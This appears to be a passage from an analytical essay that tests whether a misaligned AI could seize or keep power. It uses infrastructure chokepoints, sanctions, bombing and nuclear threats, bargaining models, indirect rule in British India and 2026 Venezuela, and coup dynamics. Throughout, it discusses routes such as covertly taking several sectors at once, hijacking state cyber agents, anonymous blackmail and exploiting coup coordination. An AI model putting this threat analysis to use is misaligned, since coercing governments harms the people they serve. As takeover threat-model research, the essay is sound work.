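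Starlink then became a chokepoint itself. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2023 that he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage as far as Sevastopol for an attack on Russian ships. This is a better example of selective denial than the attack on Viasat. Musk could refuse because he owned the service and nobody could force him out. His refusal affected one operation, and Ukraine went on making its own decisions about the war.

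Farrell and Newman report that 97% of internet traffic between continents travels through roughly 300 undersea cables. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them off Egypt, and much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down. Companies rerouted traffic, and repair ships mended the cables within about two weeks. The repair depended on ships reaching the cables safely, and an AI with no forces at sea could not prevent that.

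### How often economic pressure works

In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined 115 cases of economic sanctions since 1914, in which one country cut another off from trade or finance to change its behaviour. They counted 40 as successes, about a third. They scored each case from one to four, separately, on how far the target had complied and how much the sanctions had contributed, then multiplied the two scores and called nine or more a success. A case could therefore count as a success if the target complied in part and the sanctions contributed modestly.

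Robert Pape, a political scientist, reviewed the same 40 successes in a 1997 article and accepted five of them. He argued that military force or the threat of it had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. He found no evidence that the target had conceded in another eight, classed six as ordinary trade disputes, and judged three too unclear to call. By his count, sanctions had worked in under 5% of the 115 cases.

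Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could replace force, while she and her co-authors had asked whether they helped, often alongside other measures. In their 2007 edition, they again found success in about a third of 204 episodes. The rate was 51% when the aim was a modest change of policy and about 30% for all other aims, including changing a government. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has pointed out that such counts may understate how often sanctions work, because when a threat succeeds at once, no sanction is imposed.

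Pape's question is closer to the one an AI would face. Countries that impose sanctions usually have armies, and their targets know it. The 18 cases that Pape attributes to force are not precedents for an AI with no forces on the ground, unless it has some other way to threaten violence. Even on the more favourable count, most successes were single concessions, and economic pressure has seldom made a government take orders indefinitely.

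An AI might keep up economic pressure for longer than any elected government could, because it has no voters or exporters asking it to settle. When China resisted American tariffs in 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths and closed its market to American goods, expecting farm states to press Washington to moderate its demands. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Washington rolled back its tariffs and narrowed some proposed export restrictions. The pressure worked partly because American politicians had to answer to farmers.

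Longer pressure also gives the target more time to adapt. According to War on the Rocks, Japan found other suppliers of rare earths and invested in new capacity after a 2010 dispute with China sent prices soaring. Europe replaced most of its energy imports from Russia in less than two years. Fishman finds that countries begin adapting as soon as a restriction takes effect, sometimes including countries that have not yet been targeted. China began building its own payment system after seeing the United States sanction Russia in 2014. The system now has about 1,700 participating institutions, far fewer than SWIFT but enough to carry a meaningful amount of trade in an emergency.

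### Many chokepoints at once

All these cases involve one or two sectors at a time, while most others kept working. An AI might quietly enter the power grid, phone networks, payment systems and ports over months, then hold them all at once. Software has practical advantages over armies in doing this. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, observe that a rogue weapon such as a drone soon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, which limits the damage it can do. Cyber agents can copy themselves and need none of these supplies. Dubber and Lazar also expect states to build such agents to attack electricity, fuel and water, since threatening basic services is a strong form of coercion. A misaligned AI might then take over agents that governments had already built for such attacks.

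Holding several sectors at once would make recoveries like those described above harder. The Ukrainian crews needed vehicles, fuel and a way to learn which substations were down, and Viasat needed factories and couriers. If each sector's repair depends on another sector that has also failed, both the daily cost and the time to recover go up. If losing the phones as well as GPS doubled both, the total cost would quadruple from $30 billion to $120 billion (again, this is only arithmetic). People also can't move to an alternative when one actor or coalition controls all of them. In the three years after Russian reserves were frozen, Fishman notes, the dollar gained share in international payments from the euro, the pound and the yen, because their issuers had joined the freeze and so seemed just as risky.

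The more an AI shuts down, the less anyone can do what it asks. A government with no electricity, phones or money has trouble carrying out any orders, including the AI's. That government also has little left to lose by ordering every data centre closed, and the AI would have revealed itself to people who might otherwise have kept arguing about whether it existed. The AI's own machines draw on the same grids. The AI also relies on chokepoints that other people own, since Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips and four American companies supply over 70% of cloud computing. Governments have jurisdiction over the owners and could use those chokepoints against the AI.

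Secrecy helps an AI only up to a point. It can watch through a hub for years without anyone knowing, as the Treasury did through SWIFT, and use what it learns to make money or anticipate its opponents. Coercion can't be hidden the same way, because the victim has to receive the demand. An AI could send threats under a false name, and a blackmailed official might never learn who sent them. To command a whole country, though, it would have to show that it could cut off the power, and engineers would then start looking for it.

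Ukraine restored power in hours because its grid still had switches that people could operate by hand, and people who knew how. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016 that many control systems in the American grid had no such manual backup, so crews there might take much longer. Dubber and Lazar therefore recommend keeping "analogue redundancy", meaning equipment that works without computers. If utilities go on cutting staff and automating, getting a substitute working could take months instead of hours, and a threat that would fail today might succeed.

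But if AI systems ran the substations, drove the repair vehicles and made the spare parts, as in the heavily automated world that Christiano describes, they could keep human crews out or refuse to make repairs. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid could do neither. While human crews still work at the substations, an AI can control the grid only as long as it does damage faster than they can repair it, unless it can threaten harm that no crew can repair.

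## Could an AI rule by threatening bombardment or mass destruction?

A threat of mass killing might succeed where blackouts and frozen accounts fail, because people can restore or replace the systems they lose but cannot bring back the dead. To rule this way, an AI would have to keep people obeying out of fear, day after day. States have often tried to compel each other with bombers and nuclear weapons, mostly with poor results.

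### What a threat needs

A compellent threat between states, meaning one that tries to make someone act, requires the ability to hurt, credibility, a clear demand, and assurance that obedience will end the danger. A kidnapper who wants a ransom needs the same things. He must have the child, or convincingly seem to, and the parents must believe he would harm the child if they refused, know how much to pay and where to leave it, and expect to get the child back. If one of these is missing, even a terrified victim may sensibly refuse, as when parents have no reason to pay because they think the kidnapper will kill the child anyway.

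Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. A threat to destroy a whole country is frightening but hard to believe, since whoever made it would gain nothing from the ruins. Killing the other side's leaders shows that the attacker is serious, but their successors may doubt that giving in would save them.

*Standoffs*, a chapter on nuclear coercion by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, adds that a target may concede for reasons other than pain. A government may give up a province, for example, because it expects to lose it anyway. A state with a strong army can therefore threaten both to take what it wants and to hurt the owner, while an AI with no forces on the ground can only threaten to hurt the owner.

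### Bombing

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Robert Pape examined all 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. For each one, he asked whether the target had accepted the attacker's demands and how much bombing had contributed compared with armies and navies.

Pape distinguished four strategies. Punishment hurts civilians or the economy until the government gives in. Risk increases the damage step by step so that the target fears what comes next. Decapitation kills leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Denial attacks the target's military strategy so that the target expects to lose what it is fighting for, however much it suffers.

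Pape found that coercion succeeded mostly through denial. His later article on the same argument, *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), concludes that punishment rarely if ever works and that decapitation seldom wins concessions by itself. He adds that when coercion works, it is seldom much quicker or cheaper than winning the war outright.

Pape compares two American bombing campaigns against North Vietnam. From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed the North to make it end the insurgency in the South, and failed. In 1972 a similar campaign helped bring the North to the negotiating table and halted its operations in the South for several years, although it killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage. Pape attributes the difference to a change in the North's strategy. In the 1960s it had relied on guerrillas, who needed little that aircraft could destroy, but in 1972 it invaded with a conventional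 army, which aircraft and South Vietnamese troops could stop together.

An AI trying to rule a country would usually face opponents more like the guerrillas. Denial works against an army that is trying to take or keep a place. People who go on running their own towns are not mounting an offensive that the AI could defeat, so it would have to rely on punishment, the strategy with the worst record.

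Japan is the obvious counterexample, since it surrendered days after the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945. Pape argues that Japan gave in because a naval blockade and the Soviet attack in Manchuria had ruined its plan for defending the home islands. Many historians give the bombs a larger role. The timing fits both explanations, because the Soviet Union attacked between the two bombings. Either way, Japan was already losing a war against large armies and navies.

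Kosovo in 1999 is the strongest case for air power alone. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, withdraw his forces from the province and admit an international force. He agreed, though NATO had not fought on the ground. The military historian John Keegan, who had doubted this was possible, wrote that it proved air power alone could win a war.

Pape accepts that Kosovo is the one case in a century where punishing civilians may have worked, but he thinks the threat of invasion mattered more. The bombs killed about 500 Serb civilians, a modest number by historical standards, and attacks on new strategic targets were becoming rarer when Milošević gave in. NATO was widening roads in Albania, had put more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and was calling up reserves. That Milošević feared an invasion is still an inference, since NATO had not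 decided to launch one. Russia had also stopped backing him, and NATO had dropped an earlier demand for free movement throughout Yugoslavia.

Whatever persuaded Milošević to accept it, the agreement let about 50,000 foreign troops into Kosovo, and those troops, rather than the bombing, kept his forces from returning. The bombing obtained one large concession from a government that still ruled the rest of the country.

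According to War on the Rocks, critics of Pape found his four categories too mechanistic. A single campaign can frighten civilians, weaken an army and isolate leaders at once, so it is hard to tell which effect mattered. His list also covers only campaigns that took place, so it leaves out threats that worked before any bombs fell, which a study of threats would include.

### Nuclear threats

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force unless another changed its behaviour or gave something up. They left out demands between states already at war. They counted a threat as successful only if the target complied without a major military campaign. The ultimatum to Iraq to leave Kuwait therefore counts as a failure because Iraq rejected it, even though the coalition went on to win the Gulf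 War.

According to the Arms Control Association's book review *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, compellent threats succeeded 20% of the time when made by nuclear states and 32% when made by other states. Nuclear states did no better against opponents without nuclear weapons, at 16%. But they succeeded only ten times in total, so a few different outcomes would change their rate considerably. The figures are good evidence that nuclear weapons add little to a compellent threat, and only weak evidence that they make one less effective.

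Sechser and Fuhrmann offer three reasons why nuclear threats are a poor means of coercion. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing a disputed city or territory, because they may destroy it. Using them would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. And a coercer's survival is rarely at stake, so the target doubts that it would accept those consequences. Britain had nuclear weapons in 1956 and still could not make Egypt reopen the Suez Canal. American nuclear weapons did nothing to free the hostages in Tehran from 1979 to 1981.

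Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in the same journal issue. He studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in international crises and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to prevail. In his account, neither side would choose a nuclear war, but the side that would suffer less from one can let a crisis become more dangerous, so the other backs down first. He called the result "strong and unambiguous" on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, and said it also held in a sample of all states.

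Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Kroenig used a well-established database of crises, and *Standoffs* objects that about 85% of the crises in it contain no coercive threat. For example, the database records the rescue of hostages in the Congo in 1964 as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither country had threatened the other. Some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's choices are also debatable. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* questioned how they decided which state was the challenger in the Cuban missile crisis. The reviewers also pointed out that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could bias the comparison.

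Success rates may also be a poor measure of power if stronger states ask for more. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90% of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and both succeed half the time. The strong states gain three times as much with the same success rate. An AI that asked for power over everyone would be making a larger demand than almost any in the data, so a low success rate for modest demands is a bad sign for it.

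Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps have overlooked how states come to be in a crisis. A government that knows it would lose a nuclear confrontation usually avoids one, so the crises that do occur tend to be between evenly matched states and understate the value of nuclear superiority. But a target surprised by a threat has had no chance to stay out, so a big advantage in destructive power should help. Their 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%.

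An AI's threat would probably surprise governments, which can't avoid a quarrel with an opponent they haven't noticed. If Downes and Glaser are right, the historical record understates what an AI could get with such a threat, at least the first time.

### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, after indirect talks about its nuclear programme had failed. They said they aimed to change the regime and attack Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). They did not send an army to occupy the country.

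The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with the head of the Revolutionary Guards, the chief of the general staff and the defence minister. President Trump told Iranians to take over their government when the bombing ended. He promised immunity to soldiers and police who laid down their weapons and threatened the rest with death.

The government survived. On 8 March it made Khamenei's son Mojtaba supreme leader. On 17 March an Israeli strike killed Ali Larijani, the security chief, whom many people considered the country's actual leader, and others took over his work. No mass uprising followed. Extensive protests had begun in late December, but the security forces had stayed loyal, and few people wanted to face them unarmed. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, had also told his supporters to stay at home until he called on them. By 20 March the Israeli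 prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was saying that "you can't do revolutions from the air" and that a ground component was necessary.

Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, attribute the government's survival partly to "mosaic defence", a doctrine the Revolutionary Guards adopted in 2005 that spreads command among many units so they can keep fighting if the leaders die. Iran also expanded the war to places where its opponents were vulnerable. The British foreign secretary told MPs that by 17 March Iran had fired more than 900 missiles and 3,000 drones across 13 countries (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Air defences intercepted most of them, but some hit ports, airports and oil and gas facilities.

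Iran's most effective response was to close the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The Revolutionary Guards attacked and boarded merchant ships and laid mines, and tanker traffic almost stopped. Oil rose from below $100 a barrel to a peak of $126. Trump threatened to destroy Iran's infrastructure unless it reopened the strait. On 7 April, shortly before his deadline, the two sides announced a ceasefire that was meant to reopen it, as Chatham House's *US–Iran ceasefire* (2026) reports.

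The threat may have worked briefly, but it didn't produce a settlement. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and on 13 April the American navy began to blockade Iranian ports. In May it began escorting merchant ships but stopped after a day or two. Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum in June to end the war and both blockades, leaving sixty days to settle the nuclear terms. The two sides disagreed almost at once about its meaning. Trump had said the strait would be permanently free of tolls, while Iran's foreign ministry said Iran could still charge for services, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

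In July Iran attacked three tankers. Alliance News' *Opening Strait of Hormuz to shipping is "priority" for UK government* reports that American forces hit about 90 targets in one night and Trump declared the deal over. The United States renewed its blockade a week later. American forces carried out more strikes around the beginning of September, when Trump again urged Iranians to rise up.

That month Iran offered a seven-day plan for reopening the strait, which it later shortened to two days. In return, it still wanted the United States to end the war on all fronts, unfreeze Iranian assets, lift oil sanctions and end the blockade, according to The Korea Times' *Iran says in 'intensive' negotiations with US to avert war* (2026). Its foreign minister added that Washington must reduce its troops in the region. At the start of December, Qatar was still trying to revive the talks after months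 of deadlock, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

On 4 December 2026, Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions in full. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* (2026) reports that the American blockade had turned back 163 vessels by then, and that Trump no longer thought he needed a deal. The White House said shipping lanes through the strait were open, and Gulf oil exports had recovered. Still, oil cost over 30% more than before the war. Counts of deaths in Iran range from about 3,400 to more than 7,600.

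Nine months of bombing, blockade and assassination had not made Iran submit. But this was an imperfect test of what a threat can do, because American demands were unclear and Washington offered little assurance. One of Iran's seven conditions, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), is a guarantee that the attacks will not happen again. American aims shifted between a new government, the nuclear programme, missiles and the strait. A government can't expect to benefit from complying with a demand for its own removal, and Trump acknowledged that the strikes had killed several people he had considered as possible replacements. The United States and Israel also held back from the worst they could have done, so the war is better evidence about limited bombing than about a credible threat of extermination.

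Holding ground also lets a force replace weapons it loses to bombing. The Strait of Hormuz is about 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and Iran holds the northern shore. American aircraft began a campaign to reopen it in March, bombing buried missile sites and sinking minelayers, and an Israeli strike killed the officer in charge of the blockade. In August American officials said the navy had cleared the mines from the main shipping lanes. But the data firm Kpler counted at least 19 attacks on vessels in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November. Iran could keep attacking because its forces still occupied the coast and could bring out more weapons. An AI that had only broken into a few shipping companies' computers could not have done that.

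Even so, Iran's coast gave it more power to do harm than to force concessions. Some tankers got through with American help, and by one preliminary estimate, oil flows through the strait had returned to about four-fifths of their pre-war level by October. Washington had met few of Iran's demands. Shuker and Milburn's claim in July that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace" now looks premature. Iran and the United States can each do the other serious harm, but neither has been able to make the other give way.

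### When the threat comes from an AI

An AI would differ from the United States in ways that make its threats more credible. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that states hesitate to use nuclear weapons because of the backlash and because their survival is seldom at stake. An AI that had openly turned on humanity would have little support left to lose, and it might expect people to shut it down if it did nothing. It would also have no population to retaliate against.

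An AI has data centres, and people know where most of them are, so governments could threaten to cut their power or destroy them. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that many may stand inside human cities, so bombing them would kill large numbers of people. Police could instead enter a data centre in their own city, as long as the AI had no guards there. But losing one site might not hurt the AI much if it had copies elsewhere.

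An AI that needed human workers would also weaken its own position by killing them, so a threat to kill everyone would be hard to believe. It could still threaten one city at a time, since it could survive losing a city whose workers it didn't need. Its credible threats would then be smaller than its weapons allowed, and governments might find them easier to resist.

The demand itself is a harder problem. Milošević could hand over Kosovo and keep ruling Serbia, and a family that pays a ransom hopes to have no further dealings with the kidnapper. An AI that wanted permanent power would be asking people to give up everything they could later use to resist, in return for a promise that nobody could enforce. Goldstein's paper shows why such a bargain can fail even when both sides would prefer it to war.

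### Bargaining with an AI

Goldstein uses the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 model, in which two sides compete for a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot and the winner takes the rest. If the AI would win with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI on average, and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humanity.

Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Each can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total from fighting, so both do better with any agreement that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. The range of such agreements is as wide as the fraction that war would destroy, so in principle there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war.

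An AI that wanted to rule would be demanding nearly the whole pot, and in this model people would accept that only if war left them with almost nothing. Weapons of mass destruction could put both sides in that position. If war would destroy 90% of the pot and the odds were even, fighting would be worth 0.05 of the original pot to each side, so either would rather concede up to 0.95 than fight. The threat of destruction therefore makes almost any division possible but doesn't determine who gets the better share. That would depend on which side seemed more willing to risk disaster, much as in Kroenig's account of nuclear crises.

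Goldstein uses the same *d* for both sides. If the weapons killed people but left intact everything the AI wanted, war would be worth 0.5 to the AI instead of 0.05, and it could hold out for at least half. If the AI needed those people, war would be worth less to it again. A self-sufficient AI could therefore demand more than one that depended on people, even with the same weapons.

War is more likely when the two sides disagree about the odds. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, people think it has a 10% chance, and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. The AI will then insist on at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the total. People will concede at most 28%, because they expect to get 72% by fighting. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely. Test scores don't translate into chances of military victory, nobody has fought a war like this before, and many people may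 refuse to believe that software could defeat them. Both sides would also have reason to bluff. An AI could prove its strength by carrying out an attack, but that would start the fighting it wanted to avoid.

Growing AI power creates another obstacle. In a simple example, people and an AI divide a pot worth 1 in each of two years, and a war this year would settle both years and destroy a fifth of each pot. The AI would have a 10% chance of winning now but a 90% chance next year. If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they wait, the AI can insist on at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 next year, which leaves them at most 0.28. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, they would get only 1.28 in total, so they should fight now. The AI can foresee this and may strike first. It could prevent the war by promising not to use its later strength, but nobody could hold it to that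 promise.

Some bargains themselves change the balance of power between the parties. Goldstein's examples include bargains over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people may keep an off-switch. The Golan Heights posed a similar problem for Israel and its neighbours in 1967, because whoever held the high ground would be stronger in the next dispute. Submission to an AI would be an extreme case, so people would have a reason to refuse even a mild first demand, such as giving up control of one laboratory.

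Goldstein limits the model to AI with roughly human-level power. Far stronger systems might lose almost nothing in a war, and he compares them to people stepping on anthills. Such an AI might not bother with threats. The model also treats humanity as one side, whereas real governments might compete for the AI's favour, and some might submit in the hope that it would spare them and ruin their rivals.

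Coercion also requires limits on violence, and each side must trust the other to keep them. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets a payoff of 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

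Human armies limit their fighting partly by observing lines that both sides recognise, such as a river, a border, or the difference between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory of its own, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return for its restraint. Goldstein therefore suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a conflict could focus on its borders. An AI with no land or anything else to defend is hard to punish, but people also have less reason to trust a settlement with it.

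Threats would work better for an AI that only wanted to be left alone. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats can be credible in self-defence, and an AI that threatened anyone who attacked its machines would be making that kind of threat. North Korea's nuclear weapons probably help to keep foreign armies out, but South Korea does not take orders from Pyongyang. An AI that wanted its orders carried out in every town would need people there to enforce them, and governments already employ such people.

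## Could an AI rule through the governments and companies already in place?

Every working state already has police, courts, tax offices and power companies. An AI that could command the people who run them would not have to send anyone of its own. Empires often governed through local officials and institutions, which historians call indirect rule. The outside ruler supplies threats, money and instructions, and local officials are there to collect taxes, guard warehouses and arrest people who refuse to obey.

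The officials need a reason to take part. An outside ruler usually lets them keep their posts and incomes, protects them from rivals at home, and shows that he can remove them. An official who accepts may be safer than before, as long as he obeys. The ruler avoids the expense of running the country, but he learns only what his officials report, and his orders take effect only if they are willing to enforce them.

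### British India

In 1931 India had about 350 million inhabitants. Fewer than 170,000 were British, including some 60,000 in the army and police. The Indian Civil Service, which ran the districts, had little more than a thousand members, some of them Indian, or roughly one member for every 300,000 people. Indians did nearly all the other work of government as clerks, constables and tax collectors. Around 150,000 more served as soldiers, mostly under British officers.

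About three-quarters of the population lived in provinces that Britain governed through this administration. The rest lived in more than 500 princely states, which Britain ruled indirectly in the strict sense. A prince kept his own courts, taxes and officials, left defence and foreign policy to the British, and accepted a British adviser, called the resident. Many princes had agreed by treaty to pay for a British-commanded force in or near their territory.

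Britain could also replace a prince without replacing his state. In 1875 it accused Malhar Rao, the ruler of Baroda, of trying to poison the British resident. A commission split over whether he was guilty, but Britain deposed him anyway for misgovernment and gave the throne to a twelve-year-old from another branch of the family. Baroda went on collecting its own taxes and running its own courts.

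A British-led army backed all of this. It was small for the size of the country, with about six soldiers for every 10,000 inhabitants, but its commanders could send it wherever people rebelled, and people rarely rebelled everywhere at once. In 1857, most of the Indian soldiers in the Bengal army mutinied, and British administration disappeared from much of northern India within weeks, because landowners and local officials no longer expected anyone to punish them for ignoring it. Britain needed more than a year to recover the north, using troops from overseas, recruits from the Punjab, and the armies of Madras and Bombay, which had mostly stayed loyal. It then raised the proportion of British soldiers from about one for every five Indian soldiers to about one for every two, and kept most of the artillery in British hands.

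The British would send a regiment against a governor who ignored them, so an AI copying this system would need its own way to enforce its orders.

### Venezuela since January 2026

The United States has recently made a government obey on important matters without stationing an army in its country. On 16 December 2025 President Trump ordered a "total and complete blockade" of Venezuelan oil shipments under American sanctions. On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, killed dozens of people, and took President Nicolás Maduro and his wife to New York to face drug charges. The blockade continued, and by 9 January the Americans had seized five tankers, one after a two-week chase that ended in the Atlantic, according to Long War Journal's *US seizes more tankers, courts oil companies as post-Maduro Venezuela takes shape* (2026).

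The United States left the rest of the Venezuelan government in place. A classified CIA assessment had concluded that senior Maduro loyalists were best able to keep the country stable. Geo News' *CIA concludes 'regime loyalists' best suited to lead Venezuela after Maduro* (2026) gives this as one reason Trump backed Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez. He passed over the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, and Edmundo González, whom the State Department had called the rightful winner of the 2024 presidential election. The army recognised Rodríguez, and the National Assembly swore her in on 5 January. Trump warned that if she did not do what was right, she would pay a price "probably bigger than Maduro".

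The United States took control of Venezuela's oil money within days. On 6 January the two governments reported a deal to ship 30 to 50 million barrels of stranded oil to the United States. An executive order of 9 January required that the proceeds of Venezuelan oil sales go into American government accounts, and that the State Department and the Treasury approve every payment out of them. *Venezuelan Gov’t Claims Full Control of Oil Revenues as NABEP Operations Advance*, in the Orinoco Tribune, which is hostile to the American intervention, reports that Caracas had received $500 million by early February from sales worth perhaps $2 billion, and that shipments to Cuba and China had stopped. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the money was mainly to keep the Venezuelan government functioning.

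Caracas disputes part of this. Jorge Rodríguez, the head of the National Assembly and the acting president's brother, said in the autumn that Venezuela controlled all the proceeds of its oil sales, though he did not say which accounts they went into. Whatever the exact terms, a government that depends on oil money has trouble paying its police and soldiers if somebody else can stop the payments. American control over those payments began with the use of ships and boarding parties to determine where the tankers could go.

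By May Rodríguez had also signed a bill that gave foreign companies greater rights over the oil sector (Qazinform, *Venezuela after Maduro*, 2026). On 28 August the US and Venezuelan governments announced an agreement covering 17 oil fields with an estimated 65 billion barrels. *US secures 100-year concessions in Venezuela oil deal* (Güngör, 2026) sets out the terms that the White House published. A private company, North American Blue Energy Partners, holds the concessions, and the Pentagon receives a free 35% stake in that company's parent. The State Department may buy 20% of the output at cost. American law and courts govern the agreement, most of the company's directors must be American citizens, and Washington can veto appointments to the board.

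The US and Venezuelan governments describe the agreement differently. Rodríguez told Venezuelans that it would last 25 years, while the White House says the concessions run for 100 years. Her government forecast $209 billion in tax revenue. Orinoco Tribune's *Venezuela, US Announce Controversial Oil Deal as Terms Remain Unclear* reports that the economist Francisco Rodríguez divided that by 65 billion barrels and got $3.22 a barrel, less than 5% of the price at the time.

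All of this happened without an American garrison. In early November a senior State Department official said the embassy in Caracas had one full-time military attaché and a few Marines, according to The New York Times. The two governments were negotiating a legal framework for visiting American forces, but officials described bases as a distant prospect. Later that month Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, went to Caracas to announce an agreement on joint training and intelligence sharing. He said Venezuela had become "a compliant security partner", according to WFTV's *US and Venezuela sign a deal to reestablish military ties*.

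### What Washington did not get

Venezuela still has no date for a presidential election. The term that the country's supreme court allowed Rodríguez ran out in July, but she has stayed in office. Hundreds of political prisoners remain in jail, and Gulf News' *Hegseth makes surprise trip to Venezuela, inks defence pact* reports that Washington has allowed much of the authoritarian state to survive. The defence minister who met Hegseth had run Maduro's secret service for nine years.

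The old security forces could also undo a concession soon after making it. In February the authorities freed the opposition politician Juan Pablo Guanipa after eight months in detention. Armed men abducted him a few hours later, and he was soon under house arrest with an ankle monitor, according to The Cipher Brief's *Washington's Venezuelan Gamble*. Machado returned to the country only in October, after seven failed attempts. Her supporters blamed the government for the failures.

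It is hard to tell how much of this Washington wanted but could not get. Seelke writes in *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy*, a report for the US Congress, that the administration has used its leverage mainly to keep the country stable and secure resource deals. Its plan puts elections last, and officials have suggested late 2027 or early 2028. The Atlantic Council's *Updating the Democratic Transition Framework to chart a way forward in Venezuela* (2026) argues that the United States has enough leverage to demand much more. So far, Rodríguez has been able to obey Washington and stay in office. Nobody knows whether she would hold an election she expected to lose, so the case is good evidence of coercion but weaker evidence of control.

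The oil is also mostly still underground. Venezuela has about 17% of the world's proven reserves but produces about 1% of its oil, and years of neglect have damaged the industry. In January the head of ExxonMobil called the country "un-investable", according to Ynet's *US and Venezuela strike massive oil deal covering 65 billion barrels* (2026). American companies have been signing contracts since then, including oil and power deals at the start of December (Mendoza, *US Energy Official Visits Venezuela Again*, 2026). But turning a concession into oil depends on people in Venezuela continuing to work on it for years.

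### Why the case may not generalise

American demands on Venezuela were limited. The country already wanted to sell oil, and the United States changed who bought it, who held the proceeds and who owned the fields. It did not ask the government to disarm or give up power permanently. An AI seeking control of humanity would have to ask for something closer to that.

The raid also left the state intact. The same ministers, judges and policemen went to work afterwards, so someone was there to take instructions. In the war on Iran, by contrast, American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader and several of his commanders, and their successors fought on. The difference may be due more to the people who inherited each state, and what they thought they could keep, than to the attacks.

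Washington also had a replacement ready. Machado's movement claims the support of most Venezuelans, so Rodríguez knew Trump could back somebody else. An outside ruler can more easily carry out a threat to remove a country's rulers when they have a domestic rival, because he needn't govern the country himself if they refuse his demands. An AI could use domestic rivals in the same way, provided some of them were willing to take power on its terms.

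The arrangement is less than a year old. Soon after the raid, Iria Puyosa, a Venezuelan researcher quoted in Atlantic Council's *What to watch in a post-Maduro Venezuela*, noted that Rodríguez did not appear to have the support of every faction of the ruling party. She has lasted longer than that might have suggested, but Vanguardia's *EU busca establecer una presencia militar a largo plazo en Venezuela* reports that experts estimate 10% to 20% of Venezuelans, including people in the armed forces, still support the anti-American movement that Hugo Chávez founded. The outside ruler's policy may also change. Democrats will control both houses of the American Congress from January 2027, and Caraota Digital's *¿Qué podría hacer el nuevo Congreso de EEUU respecto a Venezuela?* (2026) reports that Congress could limit or forbid an American troop presence, attach conditions to sanctions relief,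 and demand information about the economic deals.

The lack of a garrison also makes Venezuela look like stronger evidence that an AI could rule this way than it is. American soldiers landed in the capital, took President Maduro from his residence and left, and Rodríguez has reason to believe that they could return for her. An AI with access to Venezuelan banks and phone networks, but no helicopters or soldiers, could have threatened her with blackmail or poverty. But Maduro had stayed in power while the economy shrank by more than three-quarters between 2013 and 2021, a collapse that American sanctions made worse from 2019.

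### Taking a state with a few battalions

An AI that could not frighten a government into obedience might try to replace it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, considers how a small group could do this. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, each of several hundred soldiers, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

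To see why this can work, suppose plotters control four of an army's 100 battalions, all four in the capital, and loyal commanders would need 20 to defeat them. A commander who attacks alone will lose and may be shot for it, so he will attack only if he expects about 19 others to join him. If the plotters arrest the chief of staff, occupy the broadcasting station and announce that the army supports them, each commander may conclude that the others are staying in their barracks. If so, the other 96 battalions will give way, although most of their officers oppose the coup.

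The same reasoning explains how a coup can collapse without a battle. In April 1961 four retired French generals used paratroopers and other units to seize Algiers, hoping to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appeared on television and radio and forbade soldiers to obey them. Conscripts heard the speech on portable radios, and each knew that the others had heard it too. Many refused to cooperate, and the generals' support fell apart within days.

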